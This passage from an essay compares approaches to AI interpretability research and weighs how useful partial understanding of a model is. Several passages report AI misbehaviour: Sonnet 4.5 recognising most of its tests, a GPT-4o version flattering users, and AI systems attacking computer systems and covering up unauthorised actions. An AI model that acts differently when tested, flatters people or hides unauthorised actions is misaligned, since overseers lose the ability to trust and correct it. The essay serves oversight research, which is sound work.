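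Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows how a score could mislead. If researchers judged a steering vector only by how rarely the model mentioned being in a test, a vector that stopped the model from using the word "test" would score perfectly, though the model might recognise the test as well as ever. Anthropic's result is informative because the team also measured misconduct and compared its vectors with random features. Nanda and colleagues likewise warn that a measure becomes less reliable when people try hard to improve it, which is known as Goodhart's law. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the real goal.

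The post's main example is a tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that turns activations into text. The post claims the tool doesn't provide understanding, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description. It adds that the tool may also fail for safety purposes if it describes thoughts the model never had. The first criticism is fair, and the tool's developers list the same limitation. The second is too pessimistic, since the tool has already helped researchers find a fault, which they then confirmed in the training data.

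Research that isn't driven by tasks can also end up chasing a measure. For example, researchers reduced reconstruction error for a long time without learning how much the improvement mattered. Tasks also don't have to be about control. Nanda and colleagues recommend one in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Even predicting what a model will do after a particular change can serve as a task, and testing the prediction also tests the explanation behind it.

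### Weather without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott would give much less support to mechanistic interpretability of any kind. In AI Frontiers, they argue that scientists who study complex systems begin with high-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of single neurons. People can't fully explain even their own decisions. A driver who parks in one of two similar spaces often can't say why, because too many small factors influenced the choice.

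The article recommends representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. The article argues for working at this level because models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the parts seems to matter more than any single part.

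The article also lists disappointing results from earlier methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021 researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

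These failures are good reasons to test explanations on new data, but the comparison with weather has a weakness. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because physicists have found equations that connect temperature, pressure and wind. Nobody has found similar equations for the "honesty" or "harmfulness" of a network's activity. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed with cellular automata that only some summaries of a system follow rules of their own, and which ones do depends on the system. Researchers may have to study a network's parts to find out which summaries they can trust. Representation engineering also usually starts with a concept somebody has chosen, so it is less likely to reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

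Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". The work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year is evidence that this was too harsh. But some of its best results came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, which is much closer to representation engineering than to tracing circuits.

### Systems that people built

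Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, thinks it is too early to call interpretability impossible (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study despite the difficulty.

However, people design only the training process, not the weights it produces. A closed system, such as a large table of random answers, can also be too long to describe. Biology has made great progress without a complete account of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. The comparison with biology therefore gives good reason to expect useful discoveries about networks, but much less reason to expect a complete account of one.

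Some of those discoveries have already improved AI systems. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method that shows which parts of an image a network responds to, and it helped them design one of the best image classifiers of the time. Later, researchers found small circuits called induction heads, which help a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. That discovery led to better designs for a different type of language model. Potts thinks AI needs theories for much the same reason that structural engineers need models of the wind.

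Potts was less positive about safety, and in August 2025 still couldn't name a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users and agreed with them far too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, studying the model's circuits hadn't helped anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

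Potts then asked what someone should do if their livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, Potts would pay for and rely on a huge amount of testing by people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. But Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests are bound to become inadequate as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. An early example came within months, when Sonnet 4.5 recognised most of its tests.

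### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people might succeed at interpretability before AI models became overwhelmingly powerful, a possibility he called tantalising. He compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the comparison suits their own approach better, because an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active during a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

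For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research, including work that describes a model's thinking at higher levels than individual components.

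Lindsey's first reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability now to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model's later conduct. The second is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The third is that Anthropic had to investigate why AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and explain the causes clearly to the public.

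These are mostly reasons to work quickly, and they don't show that complete understanding is impossible. The decline of written reasoning even strengthens part of Gao's argument, because researchers who learn less from what a model writes have more need to look inside it. But a monitor that flags suspicious activations can meet that need without explaining the whole model.

### Whether the neuron findings point the other way

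Weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata had argued, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in large language models are understandable. Cammarata thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better than I'd feared". One of the retrained image networks is the first substantial network Cammarata claims to mostly understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

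Most of this is compatible with Anthropic's decision. Shone and Dunlap's study, published through an Anthropic programme ten days before the announcement, uses neurons for the kind of practical work the team now favours.

Even if we understood every neuron, we would also need to work out how neurons influence one another. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that either do nothing useful or make the model slightly worse. These arise because components communicate through the residual stream, which has too few numbers to give each feature its own. Suppose again that a network stores three features in two numbers, with directions 120° apart. One component writes the feature "the text is in French", and a later one reads the feature "the text is a contract". The connection between them has strength −½, the cosine of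 120°, although the network never learned any link between French and contracts.

A person reading the network's weights would see that connection and might take it for part of a circuit. To rule this out, they would have to check whether the two features ever occur together and whether removing the connection changes anything. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer so that they could measure how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps. So a network could be hard to understand as a whole even if its parts were perfectly clear.

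Cammarata thinks researchers made slow progress because they studied approximations, such as sparse autoencoders, instead of the networks themselves. If that is right, the slow progress is weaker evidence that complete understanding is impossible, and this may be a bad time to move people away from the problem. But the evidence is only a few months old, and as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same methods would work on models whose designs are secret. Lindsey's team had also begun to change direction before Cammarata's essay appeared, so its decision was not a judgment of the essay.

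### What the choice depends on

Whether research should still aim at complete understanding depends mostly on how much time is available. If dangerous systems could arrive within a couple of years, a method that works within a year is more useful than a theory that might be ready in ten. Nanda and colleagues give short timelines as one reason for their approach. With more time, Gao's plan of understanding a small model first and applying the lessons to larger ones becomes more attractive. AI agents complicate this comparison because they could greatly speed up work toward complete understanding. They can already run far more experiments on neurons than people could, but people would still have to understand what the agents found.

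The choice also depends on whether researchers want to find faults or to guarantee that there are none. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda, who sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says in summary that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. But a tool can help find faults even if it misses most of them, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

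Partial understanding is more useful for finding faults than for guaranteeing that there are none. Suppose a model has ten mechanisms that could each contain a serious fault, and researchers have the same chance, p, of understanding each one. If every mechanism contains a fault and understanding a mechanism is enough to find it, they will find 10p faults on average. To guarantee that there are no faults, they have to understand all ten mechanisms, which has probability p¹⁰ if success on each one is independent.

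| Chance of understanding each mechanism (p) | Faults found out of ten, on average (10p) | Chance of understanding all ten (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | Almost zero |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

The number of faults found rises in a straight line with p, so equal gains in understanding are worth the same by that measure. The chance of a guarantee stays almost flat until p reaches about 70%, then rises steeply. Raising p from 50% to 60% finds one more fault, as does raising it from 90% to 100%, but the first increases the chance of a guarantee by only half a percentage point and the second by 65 points.

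Real returns may not follow either line exactly. Nanda and colleagues think networks contain some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress mainly on the clear structure. If most faults are in that structure, the gains come early and then level off, which favours stopping well short of complete understanding. Faults in the messy part would take much longer to reach. Researchers might still offer some guarantee by calculating the most harm the messy part could do, but so far such limits have been too loose to be useful for a whole language model.

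Researchers also can't easily tell how close they are to complete understanding. Bushnaq warned that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a point. An account that looks nearly complete could therefore leave out most of what the model has learned.

Late returns are a reason to persevere only if researchers can expect to reach the end, where most of the reward comes. A team that has time to raise p from 50% to 80% would find three more faults but still have only an 11% chance of a guarantee, so it would do better to aim at finding faults than at the guarantee. Researchers could more plausibly reach the steep part of the curve in a model as small as GPT-1. The open question for Gao's plan is how much of what they learned from the small model would hold in models with thousands of times as many parameters.
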